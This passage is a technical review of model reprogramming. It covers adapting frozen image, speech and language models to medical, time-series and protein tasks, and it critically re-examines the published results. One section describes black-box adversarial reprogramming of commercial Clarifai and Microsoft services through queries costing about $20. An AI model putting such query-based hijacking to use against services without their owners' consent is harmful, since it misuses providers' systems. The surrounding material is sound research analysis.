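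Five ImageNet labels were assigned to "autism" and five others to "no autism", and the probabilities within each group were averaged. Choosing the labels the model predicted most often for each class, instead of random ones, raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

They also changed the loss to a focal loss, which multiplies the usual −log p by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class, and gives rarer classes more weight. The factor is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on the examples that the model still gets wrong.

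Tsai and colleagues trained one version of each program with exact gradients. They trained the other using only the model's outputs, estimating the gradient by making small random changes to the program and comparing the losses.

One of the other two tasks was to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, using 3,000 training images and 2,400 test images. The other was to distinguish seven types of skin lesion, using 7,800 training images and 780 test images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet 50 and of the best specialised method that Tsai and colleagues cite.

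| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Program, exact gradients | Program, outputs only | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 | 69.40 |
| Eye disease | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 | 81.36 |
| Skin lesions | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 | 78.65 |

The autism result is the most striking, mostly because fine-tuning did so badly. Answering "no autism" every time would be right for 51.4% of these people, so the fine-tuned network had learned almost nothing. The specialised network reached 69.4% on the same task, so the data were sufficient for a suitable method, though Tsai and colleagues blame the small amount of data for the poor fine-tuning result. Compared with the specialised network, the program trained with exact gradients classified about 37 more of the 1,034 people correctly, and the program trained on outputs alone classified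 about 10 more, a difference well within chance variation.

On eye disease, the specialised method was itself a fine-tuned ResNet 50, trained with extra variations of the images. It did better than either program. Tsai and colleagues had switched off such variations for every method they ran, which makes the comparison even but leaves fine-tuning weaker than it would be in practice. (The programs might also have gained from them.)

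About 70% of the original skin images belong to one class. If the test images had the same proportions, always naming that class would score about 70%, and two other fine-tuned networks, which scored 68.6% and 68.9%, would have done no better. The comparisons also lack a linear probe, so they do not show how much of the success came from the program rather than from the networks' existing features.

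### Reprogramming commercial services for about 20 dollars

Tsai and colleagues then used the outputs-only method on three models they could reach only over the internet. Two were services from the company Clarifai, one that separates unsafe images from safe ones and one that sorts images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content. The third was a traffic-sign classifier they had trained through Microsoft's Custom Vision service, which does not show customers the resulting model.

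| Original task | Labels | New task | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 2 | autism | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Content moderation | 5 | autism | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Content moderation | 5 | eye disease | 26,400 | 72.75% | $31.68 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | autism | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

(The paper's text instead gives 69.15% for the traffic-sign model.) Two of these runs are exactly at Chen's limit on classes, with two labels for two diagnoses and five labels for five grades of disease.

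The price depends on how carefully one estimates the gradient. On the traffic-sign model, a run with 1,860 queries cost $3.72 and reached 48.15% accuracy, no better than guessing, while a run for $11.16 reached 62.34%.

The Clarifai autism runs used 930 people for training and 104 for testing. The small test set gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the figures are too imprecise to rank the services against each other or against the downloaded networks. They are still clearly above chance, which is surprising for a classifier of nude pictures. The costs cover training only. At these prices, each new scan would cost another 0.1 to 0.2 cents, because the service still does the computation. That the method works does not mean the companies would have agreed to such uses.

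### How Voice2Series turns a heartbeat into a sound

*Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) reprograms speech models rather than image models. It applies them to time series, which are lists of measurements in order, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a machine's sensor readings. A sound recording is also a list of numbers in order, so a speech model can accept a time series once the series has the right length.

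Their main model recognises spoken commands. It learned from about 105,000 one-second clips in 35 classes, identifies 96.9% of test clips correctly, and has only about 200,000 weights. Suppose the new task is ECG 5000, a set of heartbeats with 140 readings each, five classes and 500 training examples. The method starts from a silent signal of about 16,000 values and places the heartbeat in it, either once or as up to ten copies at equal intervals. It then adds a trained offset:

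x′ = Pad(x) + M ⊙ θ

Pad(x) is the heartbeat surrounded by zeros. The offset θ has about 16,000 trainable numbers and is the same for every heartbeat. M is a mask that can restrict the offset to the zeros around the heartbeat, as in the 2018 formula. The training script does not apply the mask, and accuracy is about the same with or without it, according to *Voice2Series-Reprogramming*, the guide to the published code.

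Next, a fixed calculation converts the signal into a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The frozen model turns the spectrogram into 35 probabilities, one per command. Each of the five heartbeat classes gets seven commands, chosen at random without overlap, and its score is their average probability. If the seven commands for "normal" have a total probability of 0.63, its score is 0.09. Training compares the scores with the correct class, passes the gradient back through the model and the spectrogram calculation, and changes only θ.

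Tsai and colleagues had chosen ImageNet labels by frequency. Choosing the commands the same way made almost no difference, probably because heartbeats, like handwritten digits, have no natural counterparts among the model's original labels.

### The results on 30 datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 30 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series classification tasks. They used only datasets with at most ten classes, so that each class would have at least three commands. The reprogrammed model matched or beat the best earlier result on 19 of the 30 datasets, with 13 wins and 6 ties. These figures come from a corrected 2022 version of the paper; the count in the conference abstract was 22 of 31.

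The comparison was demanding in one respect, because Yang and colleagues tested their single method against whichever published method had done best on each dataset. On the other hand, they could choose among 50 combinations of settings for each dataset, and many of the datasets are tiny, such as Coffee (28 training examples) and Wine (57).

Their own baseline, the same speech model fine-tuned on the padded series with a new output layer, was much weaker, averaging 57.57%. Some of its scores are hard to explain by a shortage of data.

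| Dataset | Classes | Best earlier result | Reprogrammed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG 5000 | 5 | 94.62 | 93.96 | 58.37 |
| Plane | 7 | 100 | 100 | 9.52 |
| WormsTwoClass | 2 | 83.12 | 98.70 | 57.14 |
| FordA | 2 | 96.44 | 100 | 100 |
| FordB | 2 | 92.86 | 100 | 100 |
| Lightning2 | 2 | 86.89 | 100 | 100 |
| Wafer | 2 | 99.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 30 | | 88.02 | 89.37 | 57.57 |

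The fine-tuned model scored 9.52% on Plane, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven classes, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. It is stranger that the fine-tuned model and both reprogrammed models in the main comparison scored exactly 100% on FordA, FordB, Lightning2 and Wafer. The models compared in *Rethinking Attention Mechanism in Time Series Classification* (2022) reached at most 94% on FordA and about 82 to 84% on FordB.

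The published code does not reproduce the perfect score on FordA either. The sample runs in its guide, apparently on that dataset, end at about 92.5% test accuracy. A user who ran the script got 93% and asked about the difference, according to Ecosyste.ms' *huckiyang/voice2series-reprogramming issues and pull requests*. Another user reported a problem with how the code shifts negative labels in two-class tasks. An error that merged the two classes into one would make every model score 100%, which could explain the perfect score, but this is a guess.

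Without those four datasets, the reprogrammed model has 9 wins, 6 ties and 11 losses, and its average lead shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.7. That is still respectable for a small speech model with 16,000 trained numbers. The result supports the claim that the method was competitive with the specialised methods of the time, but not the claim that it was better.

### An error bound that is too loose to use

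Yang and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which Chen repeats in his overview. In words, the error on the new task is at most the model's error on its original task plus a penalty for the mismatch between the two kinds of data, as the model represents them. In symbols,

target risk ≤ source risk + 2√K · W₁(μ_T, μ_S)

The risk is the average distance between the model's list of probabilities and the correct answer, written as a list with 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. K is the number of labels the model has. μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of the model's raw scores, before the softmax, on its original data and on the reprogrammed data. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them, which is like the average distance that sand has to travel to turn a pile shaped like one distribution into a pile shaped like the other.

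The bound seems to offer useful advice: choose a model that is good at its original task, and train the program until the new data look like the old data from the model's point of view. But the risk can never be large. The worst possible answer puts all the probability on one wrong label, and its distance from the correct answer is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The bound therefore says nothing once the penalty alone reaches √2, which happens at

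W₁ = √2 / (2√K) = 1 / √(2K)

This is about 0.22 for a model with ten labels and about 0.12 for the speech model, which has 35. Yang and colleagues measured a related quantity, the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance, because it takes less computation than W₁. Over the 30 datasets, its mean was 1.83 and its median 1.94. If W₁ were also 1.83, the penalty would be 11.6 for ten labels and 21.6 for 35, while the risk cannot exceed 1.41. The sliced distance would have to be about fifteen times W₁ for the bound to be informative for the speech model.

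The proof also has a gap. One step bounds the average difference between the model's outputs on two independent inputs, one from each distribution, by 2√K times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. This bound fails if both distributions are the same and the model answers "yes" with certainty to half of the inputs and "no" to the rest. The distance is then zero, but two random inputs get different answers half of the time, so the average difference is √2 / 2, about 0.71. The error comes from using a different pair of labels for each pair of inputs, whereas the Wasserstein distance requires a single function for all of them.

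The distance compares all the new data with all the old data and ignores each example's class. If every "yes" example produced the scores typical of "no", and vice versa, the two distributions could match perfectly even though every answer was wrong. The swapped cats and dogs in the visual-prompting experiments were an example of this.

The measured distance is still a reasonable diagnostic. Yang and colleagues followed it through training on one dataset, where it fell along with the test loss. It also tracked accuracy when they trained the speech model's architecture on other sounds.

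| Training data of the frozen model | Clips | Distance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | 105,000 | 1.88 | 89.37 |
| Environmental sounds (ESC) | 2,000 | 2.16 | 84.48 |
| City soundscapes (TAU) | 13,900 | 2.27 | 82.61 |
| YouTube audio (AudioSet) | 2.08 million | 2.48 | 80.68 |

The distances are averages for each source dataset. The largest dataset gave the worst result, so more training data does not guarantee a better model to reprogram. Yang and colleagues suspect that the speech dataset's short clips helped. But four results are too few to establish a general rule, and newer theory from Ye and colleagues starts from the two added steps instead of the alignment of the data.

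### Later work with sound models

Later work mostly reprogrammed sound models for other audio tasks. In *A Study of Low-Resource Speech Commands Recognition based on Adversarial Reprogramming*, Yen and colleagues (2021) adapted a speech-command model to three command datasets with little training data. They matched old and new labels by similarity, which makes more sense when both sets of labels are words than when one set describes heartbeats. Other researchers applied reprogramming to music genre classification and to speech recognition in additional languages, and *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning* (2023) applied it to verifying a speaker's identity.

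Several of these projects trained the model's weights instead of keeping them frozen. Yen and colleagues combined the program with transfer learning, and Chen reports that careful fine-tuning alongside the program improved results on spoken commands and music. Someone who can change the weights seems to have little reason to rely on the program alone.

### Time-series models built for the purpose

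Chen recommends reprogramming when a field lacks good pre-trained models of its own, labelled data are scarce, or computing resources are limited. The first condition fit time series fairly well in 2021, but it no longer does.

In *MantisV2*, Feofanov, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two million artificial time series, to keep the test datasets out of its training. It learned to give similar features to two slightly cropped and stretched versions of the same series, and different features to different series. A user keeps the network frozen and trains an ordinary classifier on its features.

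*Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification* (Feofanov, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares this model with several others on all 128 UCR datasets and on 27 datasets from the UEA archive whose examples have several measurements at each time step. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on each model's frozen features. TS2Vec, a 2022 method, trains a separate network on each dataset.

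| Model | Built for | Weights | UCR | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MantisV2 | classifying time series | 2.2 million | 83.60 | 75.52 |
| TS2Vec-FM | classifying time series | 1.64 million | 83.32 | 75.30 |
| TiConvNext | images | 180.3 million | 83.47 | 73.50 |
| Chronos-2 | forecasting | 44.0 million | 82.44 | 72.43 |
| TS2Vec | one dataset at a time | 0.6 million each | 81.36 | 70.79 |

Voice2Series averaged 89.37% on its 30 datasets, but that average is not comparable with these figures because the 30 datasets are a selection and may be easier. The comparison also leaves out reprogrammed speech models, so it does not show which approach is more accurate.

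The image model trailed the best purpose-built model by 0.13 points on UCR and by 2 points on UEA, although it was about 80 times as large. *MantisV2* also reports a gain from combining its own model's features with those of an image model. Cross-domain reuse therefore still works well in 2026. In this form, the user converts the series into an input the image model accepts, extracts the internal features and trains a linear probe on them, with no learned program.

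Reprogramming is hard to justify for ordinary time series. Purpose-built networks are free to download and take little computing power to run, since they have about two million weights. A linear probe is also easier to train than an offset.

The case for reprogramming is stronger when the data are unusual and no suitable model exists for them, or when the only good model is available through a service that returns nothing but its outputs. Even then, it makes sense to start with the simpler step of fitting a classifier to the scores the service returns for the unaltered data, as Li and colleagues did with ImageNet models. This should work best when the service returns many scores. A service with two labels, such as the unsafe-image detector, in effect returns a single number for each image, which gives an output mapping little to work with. A program then has to change what the model computes,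 which takes tens of thousands of queries.

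## Reprogramming language models for forecasting and protein sequences

Voice2Series could put a heartbeat signal directly into a speech model's input, but a language model can take temperature readings or protein sequences only after they are converted into embeddings. In forecasting, the trained layers that do this conversion have grown so large that researchers disagree about whether the frozen language model contributes anything.

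### How Time-LLM makes a forecast

*TIME-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta, to predict how a series of measurements will continue. For example, the task could be to predict the next 96 hourly oil temperature readings from a piece of power-grid equipment, given the last 512.

The system rescales the 512 readings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cuts them into overlapping patches of 16 readings that start 8 readings apart. This gives ⌊(512 − 16)/8⌋ + 2 = 64 patches, including one for the padded end of the series. A trained linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers.

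The next step expresses each patch through the language model's vocabulary. Llama has 32,000 token embeddings, too many to compare with every patch, so Time-LLM learns a much smaller set of text prototypes. Each prototype is a weighted sum of the token embeddings. An attention layer then mixes the prototypes for each patch:

Z = softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q comes from the patches, K and V come from the prototypes, and d is the length of the lists being compared. If a patch has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three prototypes, attention mixes their values in the proportions 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Jin and colleagues say the prototypes learn cues such as "short up" and "steady down", which combine to describe a patch. But trained layers transform the mixture again before it reaches Llama, so the result need not resemble any word.

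The system places a written prompt in front of the patches that describes the dataset and the task, and lists the input's minimum, maximum, median, trend and strongest repeating lags. The frozen Llama processes the prompt and the patches together. The system discards the outputs at the prompt's positions and joins the rest into one list, which a trained linear layer converts into the 96 predicted readings. Training minimises the mean squared error between the predicted and true readings.

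Across eight standard datasets, Time-LLM's error averaged 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a Transformer trained from scratch on each dataset. The gap exceeded 20% when both models had only 5% of the training data.

### How much of Time-LLM is trained

Jin and colleagues count about 6.4 million trained parameters outside the language model for the 96-hour forecast. The prototypes could account for a large share of these, since 100 weighted sums over 32,000 tokens need 3.2 million weights. The total is 24 times the size of the frame that made an image classifier count squares, and about 12,500 times the number of readings in the input.

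Time-LLM keeps the language model frozen and adds the two steps used in model reprogramming. Chen writes that reprogramming can train as few parameters as there are values in the input, but does not set an upper limit.

The size of the trained parts affects what one can infer from success. In the 2018 attack, the program was a constant and the output mapping was a fixed table, neither of which can count squares, so the frozen network had to do the counting. Time-LLM's trained parts, however, could make a decent forecast without any language model. DLinear, which is little more than a trained linear layer, has an error of 0.422 on the hourly grid dataset ETTh1, compared with Time-LLM's 0.408. "Reprogramming" is a fair name for the design, but an experiment is needed to determine whether the language model contributes to the forecasts.

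The main ablations in *TIME-LLM* did not include that experiment. Jin and colleagues cut Llama to its first 8 layers, swapped it for GPT-2, and removed the prototypes or the prompt. Every change raised the error, and the swap to GPT-2 raised it by about 18% on average. The GPT-2 result suggests that the choice of language model matters, although GPT-2's shorter embeddings also change the size of the trained layers.

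### Removing the language model

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from Time-LLM and from two systems based on GPT-2, OneFitsAll and CALF, which also train a small part of the language model. For each system, they built three versions that needed less compute: one with nothing in place of the language model, one with a single trained attention layer, and one with a single trained Transformer block.

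The tests used 13 datasets and two measures of error, giving 26 comparisons for each method. At least one of the three versions without the language model beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts favor the versions without the language model, because a win by any of the three counted. If all four versions were equally good, one of those three would come first in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons, so the OneFitsAll result doesn't show a difference in either direction. The Time-LLM result is stronger. Even the version that removed the language model without replacing it had a lower error than Time-LLM in 16 comparisons and a higher one in 9, with one tie.

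The difference in cost was enormous. On weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, and the cheaper versions took about two.

Tan and colleagues report that they reproduced the original results, but their copy of Time-LLM was less accurate than the published one. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Time-LLM, published | Time-LLM, rerun | No language model | Attention layer | Transformer block |
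|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| ETTm1 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| Traffic | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Electricity | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| Influenza | 1.435 | 2.017 | 1.956 | 1.789 | 1.795 |

The best lower-compute version beats Time-LLM's published errors on only two of the eight original datasets, ETTh1 and weather. Comparing against a rerun under identical conditions is fairer, but the gap between the published and rerun results leaves some doubt about whether Time-LLM performed at its best in the rerun.

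The smaller versions probably also lack most of the trained input stage, not just the language model, since they have only 0.2 to 0.3 million parameters, while Jin and colleagues count 6.4 million outside Llama. This strengthens the practical conclusion, because an even smaller network performed as well, but it makes the experiment a less precise test of Llama's own contribution.

Tan and colleagues tested the value of pre-training separately, on CALF alone. Across eight datasets and two error measures, a language model trained on the series from random weights had the lowest error 8 times, and the original CALF 3 times. They concluded that pre-training on text helped very little. For reprogramming, the relevant comparison is between a frozen pre-trained model and a frozen random one. In their results, the pre-trained model had the lower error in 14 of 16 cases, usually by a few per cent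 or less.

Two further tests suggested that the language model wasn't helping. Shuffling the order of the readings raised Time-LLM's error on ETTh1 by 52% and the error of the version without Llama by 56%, so including Llama did not make the forecasts more sensitive to order. With only 10% of the training data, the two versions did about equally well, although one would expect prior knowledge to help when data is scarce.

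### Training on 8 billion observations

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argued that these tests were too small to reveal the benefit. Earlier systems usually learned from one dataset at a time. Qiu and colleagues trained a single system on 55 datasets at once and kept 7 others out of training, for a total of more than 8 billion observations. They evaluated it in 17 scenarios, 10 from the training sources and 7 from the unseen datasets.

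One of their designs closely follows Time-LLM, with attention over a reduced set of word embeddings and a frozen GPT-2. They compared it with two variants, one with random frozen weights and one with no language model. The table shows mean squared errors for some of the scenarios.

| Dataset | In training? | Pre-trained, frozen | Random, frozen | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | yes | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
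| Traffic | yes | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Weather | yes | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 |
| Exchange rates | yes | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Wind | no | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Solar | no | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| ZafNoo | no | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
| NASDAQ | no | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |

The pre-trained model had a lower squared error than the random one in all 17 scenarios. It was the best of the three versions in 6 of the 10 familiar scenarios and in 6 of the 7 unfamiliar ones.

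The comparison with random weights exaggerates the value of pre-training, because the random frozen model was usually worse than no model. It distorts the signal, and the trained layers have to compensate for that. Badly scaled weights may explain some of this, as with the untrained image networks of Englert and Lazić. The comparison with no language model is more informative, and it shows a clear gain mainly on unfamiliar data.

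In a second design, Qiu and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's weights. Starting from random weights beat using no language model in 7 of 10 familiar scenarios and all 7 unfamiliar ones, so a large trainable Transformer is useful even without pre-training on text. Starting from the pre-trained weights beat starting from random ones in 12 of the 17 scenarios.

To find out when the language model helps, they added a trained switch that sends each patch through GPT-2 or around it. With the frozen pre-trained model, the switch sent 17% of patches through GPT-2 on ETTh1 and 65 to 84% on the unfamiliar datasets. With random weights, the share on the unfamiliar datasets fell to between 14 and 26%. The language model was most useful for series whose statistical behaviour shifts over time. A stronger language model, Qwen-3, did not consistently improve the forecasts.

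Qiu and colleagues say that their findings overturn the earlier negative ones, but this holds only for training on many sources at once. On four of the ten familiar datasets, the version without a language model was still the most accurate, which fits what Tan and colleagues found.

### Separating the frozen model from the trained parts

Three other papers compared pre-trained language models with randomly initialised ones. *LLMODE* (2026) replaced a frozen language model with a trainable six-layer Transformer that started from random weights. Squared error rose by 4.8% in regions covered by the training data and by 31.6% in regions outside it. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) found that pre-trained GPT-2 blocks generally beat a Transformer of the same depth and width without pre-training on chaotic systems. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a pre-trained Qwen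 model reached a lower error than a randomly initialised one, even when only the input and output layers were trainable, and the advantage was largest early in training.

However, *Discrete Prototypical Memories for Federated Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) replaced the frozen GPT-2 in a forecaster called Time-FFM with small trained layers. The new model had lower error in 20 of 28 cases, with about a tenth of the parameters. In *Fusing Large Language Models with Temporal Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared a lightly tuned GPT-2 with a small Transformer. The Transformer had lower squared error on all four power-grid datasets, and GPT-2 did better on weather and influenza.

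A decisive experiment would keep the trained input and output stages, the data, the written prompt and the tuning effort the same, and change only what lies between the two stages. It would need four versions: the frozen pre-trained model, the same model with well-scaled random weights, a Transformer of the same shape trained from scratch on the series, and nothing. If the pre-trained model beats the random one, the pre-trained weights matter. The pre-trained model must also beat the version with nothing between the stages to be worth including, and beat the Transformer trained from scratch to show that pre-training on text provided something the series could not. Each version should forecast series from both familiar and unfamiliar sources.

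Qiu and colleagues' frozen pre-trained GPT-2 had a lower squared error than their GPT-2 trained from scratch in 15 of the 17 scenarios, but the two designs had different input stages, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference. Their version without a language model presumably could not use the written descriptions of the data, so part of its disadvantage may be due to missing information.

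On present evidence, a frozen language model probably contributes to forecasts for unfamiliar data sources. For a single familiar dataset, a small trained network is usually as good and needs far less compute. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no proof that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasters. *Chronicle* (Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues, 2026) cites the result of Tan and colleagues as a reason to abandon adaptation and train one model on text and time series together from the start.

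### Spelling proteins with English embeddings

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string over an alphabet of 20 letters. Vinod, Chen and Das (2023), in *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Protein Sequence Representation Learning*, fed such strings to BERT models already trained on English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They gave each amino acid an embedding built from English ones:

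V_T = Θ V_S

Each row of V_S is the embedding of an English token. V_T holds the embeddings of the amino acids, and Θ holds the trained weights. Each row of Θ may have at most k nonzero entries, so every amino acid's embedding is a combination of the embeddings of a few English tokens. For example, if embeddings had two numbers, with "stone" at (2, 0) and "rain" at (0, 1), an amino acid with weight 0.5 on "stone" and −1 on "rain" would be at (1, −1).

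Training alternates between k-SVD, an algorithm that computes sparse weights to closely reproduce the current amino-acid embeddings, and gradient descent, which then adjusts those weights to lower the loss on the protein task. The output mapping is a fixed pairing, such as "positive" for toxic and "negative" for non-toxic.

This is a purer case of reprogramming than Time-LLM. Each amino acid has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and the output mapping only renames labels, so any use of amino acid order must come from the frozen BERT.

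The next table compares the method with models pre-trained on 1.7 to 31 million protein sequences and with simpler models trained only on the labelled examples. The scores are accuracies, except for stability, which is measured by rank correlation.

| Task | Labelled examples | Reprogrammed BERT | Protein model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape of the chain | 8,678 | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.623 |
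| Stability | 21,446 | 0.849 | 0.738 | 0.660 |
| Overall fold (1,195 types) | 12,312 | 0.241 | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| Solubility | 16,253 | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
| Antibody binding | 4,000 | 0.946 | – | 0.928 |
| Antimicrobial or not | 6,489 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| Toxic or not | 8,153 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.689 |

The figures are not reliable enough to establish that an English model beat protein models on protein tasks, which would be a remarkable result. Vinod and colleagues write that their method performed best on every task, but it came last on overall fold. Other tables in the same paper give it 0.749 on local shape, 0.697 on stability and 0.893 on toxicity, all below the protein models. The toxicity model trained from scratch is also a weak baseline, since always giving the more common answer would score 0.82.

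They also claim that the method is up to 10⁵ times more data-efficient, measured as accuracy divided by the number of protein sequences used. The largest ratio in their table is about 3,800, and the measure leaves out the English text used to pretrain BERT.

### Filling in antibody loops

In *Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling*, Melnyk, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2022) reprogrammed a frozen English BERT to generate protein sequences. Antibodies recognise their targets mainly through a few variable loops. The researchers masked a loop and used the model to predict the missing amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as BERT predicts missing words in a sentence.

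Their method trains two matrices. One maps 30 protein tokens (the amino acids and some auxiliary symbols) to BERT's 30,522 English tokens, and the other maps BERT's output back. Each has 30 × 30,522 = 915,660 entries. Unlike Vinod and colleagues, they did not require sparse weights. The English embeddings almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of BERT's embedding space, so without sparsity the input matrix can give the protein tokens any embeddings. Training the 30 embeddings directly, as in a soft prompt, would therefore allow the same embeddings with only 30 × 768 = 23,040 numbers.

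They compared this with ProtBert, a model pre-trained on proteins, and with the same English BERT given new amino-acid embeddings. They fine-tuned both models in full. In the table, the first number is the percentage of amino acids that match the real loop, and the second measures how much 100 generated loops differ from one another.

| Model | Loop H1 | Loop H2 | Loop H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtBert, fine-tuned | 64.7 / 4.6 | 59.5 / 5.5 | 41.5 / 14.5 |
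| English BERT, fine-tuned | 63.6 / 5.8 | 59.1 / 7.7 | 35.6 / 59.8 |
| English BERT, reprogrammed | 56.0 / 29.1 | 53.0 / 37.9 | 32.6 / 67.4 |
| Reprogrammed, without English pre-training | 48.7 / 45.5 | 43.6 / 62.8 | 20.3 / 84.8 |

ProtBert recovered the real loops most accurately every time. Melnyk and colleagues emphasise the reprogrammed model's diversity, which helps a designer who wants many candidates. However, less accurate models also produce more varied output, and the model in the last row is both the least accurate and the most diverse. Diversity is valuable only if the loops would work. Among the first three rows, a separate protein model scored the reprogrammed loops as the most natural for H1 and H3, which is some evidence that they might work.

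The last row is also the control that Vinod and colleagues lacked. English pre-training raised recovery by 7 to 12 points, so something BERT learned from English did help with proteins. Both groups point out that proteins and English share statistical features, such as a few very common tokens and dependencies between distant positions. BERT may have learned general ways of relating distant positions that are useful in both kinds of sequence.

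Melnyk and colleagues also trained the models further to design antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. A classifier gave the reprogrammed model's designs an average neutralisation score of 76.7, compared with 74.7 for ProtBert's and 69.3 for the original antibodies. They trained the models to raise that same classifier's score, and they caution that the designs may fail in the laboratory.

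Protein researchers already have models of their own, so they have little need for an English one. Vinod and colleagues suggest that the approach would be more useful for materials such as polymers, which had no comparable models at the time.

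## What separates adaptation from hijacking

Researchers use the names of these techniques inconsistently. "Prompt tuning" can mean any change to a model's input or only the training of soft prompts, and "model reprogramming" can mean changing pixels or embeddings. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, argues that this confusion keeps people from building on each other's work, and proposes one definition that covers everything from the 2018 adversarial reprogramming attack to a typed instruction.

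### One definition for all the techniques

They define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to take on tasks outside its original training when someone changes its inputs and outputs. In symbols,

f′(x) = O( f( I(x, c) ) )

where f is the frozen model, I the input transformation and O the output mapping. The context c is information about the task, such as a few worked examples. This is the usual formula for model reprogramming with one extension: I can also act on numbers inside the model, which brings in prefix tuning.

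Methods then differ in four ways:

- format: a person writes the change, or training finds it
- location: the change acts on the raw input, the embeddings or the hidden layers
- operator: the change adds numbers to the data, joins extra pieces on to it, or passes it through a function
- output alignment: the answer is the model's output as it stands, or comes from it by a fixed rule, a table of labels or a linear layer

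| Technique | Format | Location | Operator | Output alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial program of 2018 | learned | pixels | adding | arbitrary table of labels |
| WARP | learned | embeddings | joining | trained vector for each class |
| Prompt tuning | learned | embeddings | joining | rule for reading the class name |
| Visual prompt of 2022 | learned | pixels | adding | arbitrary table of labels, or sentences with CLIP |
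| Written instruction | written by a person | tokens | joining | none, or a rule for finding the answer |

On an ordinary image classifier, the 2018 attack and the 2022 visual prompt have the same entry in every column.

For security, the most useful column is the location, because it determines how much access to the model a method needs. The definition also helps reveal when separate communities are working on the same problem. For example, WARP's class embeddings and the label-matching methods for image classifiers are both attempts at a better output mapping.

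However, Ye and colleagues apply the definition very broadly. They include systems that retrieve documents and add them to the input, prompts that show a model how to reason step by step, and even adapters, which are small trained layers inside a network. Lester and colleagues had excluded adapters from prompting because an adapter changes the function that processes the input, whereas a soft prompt only adds to that input. Their distinction seems better. If a network with added trained layers still counts as fixed, it is hard to see why a network modified with LoRA should not, and then there is little difference left between these methods and fine-tuning.

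The definition also doesn't limit how much of the task I and O may perform. Suppose someone trains a separate digit classifier and uses it to replace every handwritten 3 with a photograph of a goldfish before passing the image to a frozen ImageNet classifier. This fits the definition, even though the frozen model recognises only goldfish. Time-LLM raised the same problem in practice because its trained layers are large.

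A common definition would be more useful if it led to general laws. Ye and colleagues propose that the gap between input-level reprogramming and fine-tuning follows a power law in model size, citing Bahng and colleagues. But those experiments compared only four models, far too few to establish such a law, and the models also differed in design and training data. The definition works best as a shared vocabulary. Like the simpler formula, it leaves out who has the right to set the task, so it puts attack and adaptation in the same category.

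### How much comes from the attack

Some later methods derive directly from the attack. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that the 2018 paper inspired WARP, and Bahng and colleagues write that they follow both adversarial reprogramming and prompt tuning.

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning have a different origin. *Prefix-Tuning* starts from the way people steered GPT-3, with written instructions and a few examples, and replaces the written words with trained numbers. Lester and colleagues present prompt tuning as a simplification of prefix tuning, although they developed it at about the same time as prefix tuning and WARP. Neither paper cites Elsayed and colleagues. The 2018 paper may still have influenced the two methods, especially prompt tuning, since Lester's team also worked at Google, but the earlier work on prompts is enough to explain both.

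Both papers do cite AutoPrompt, whose search method came from research on attacks against text classifiers. This links them indirectly to adversarial research, but the link is weak because soft prompts do not use that method.

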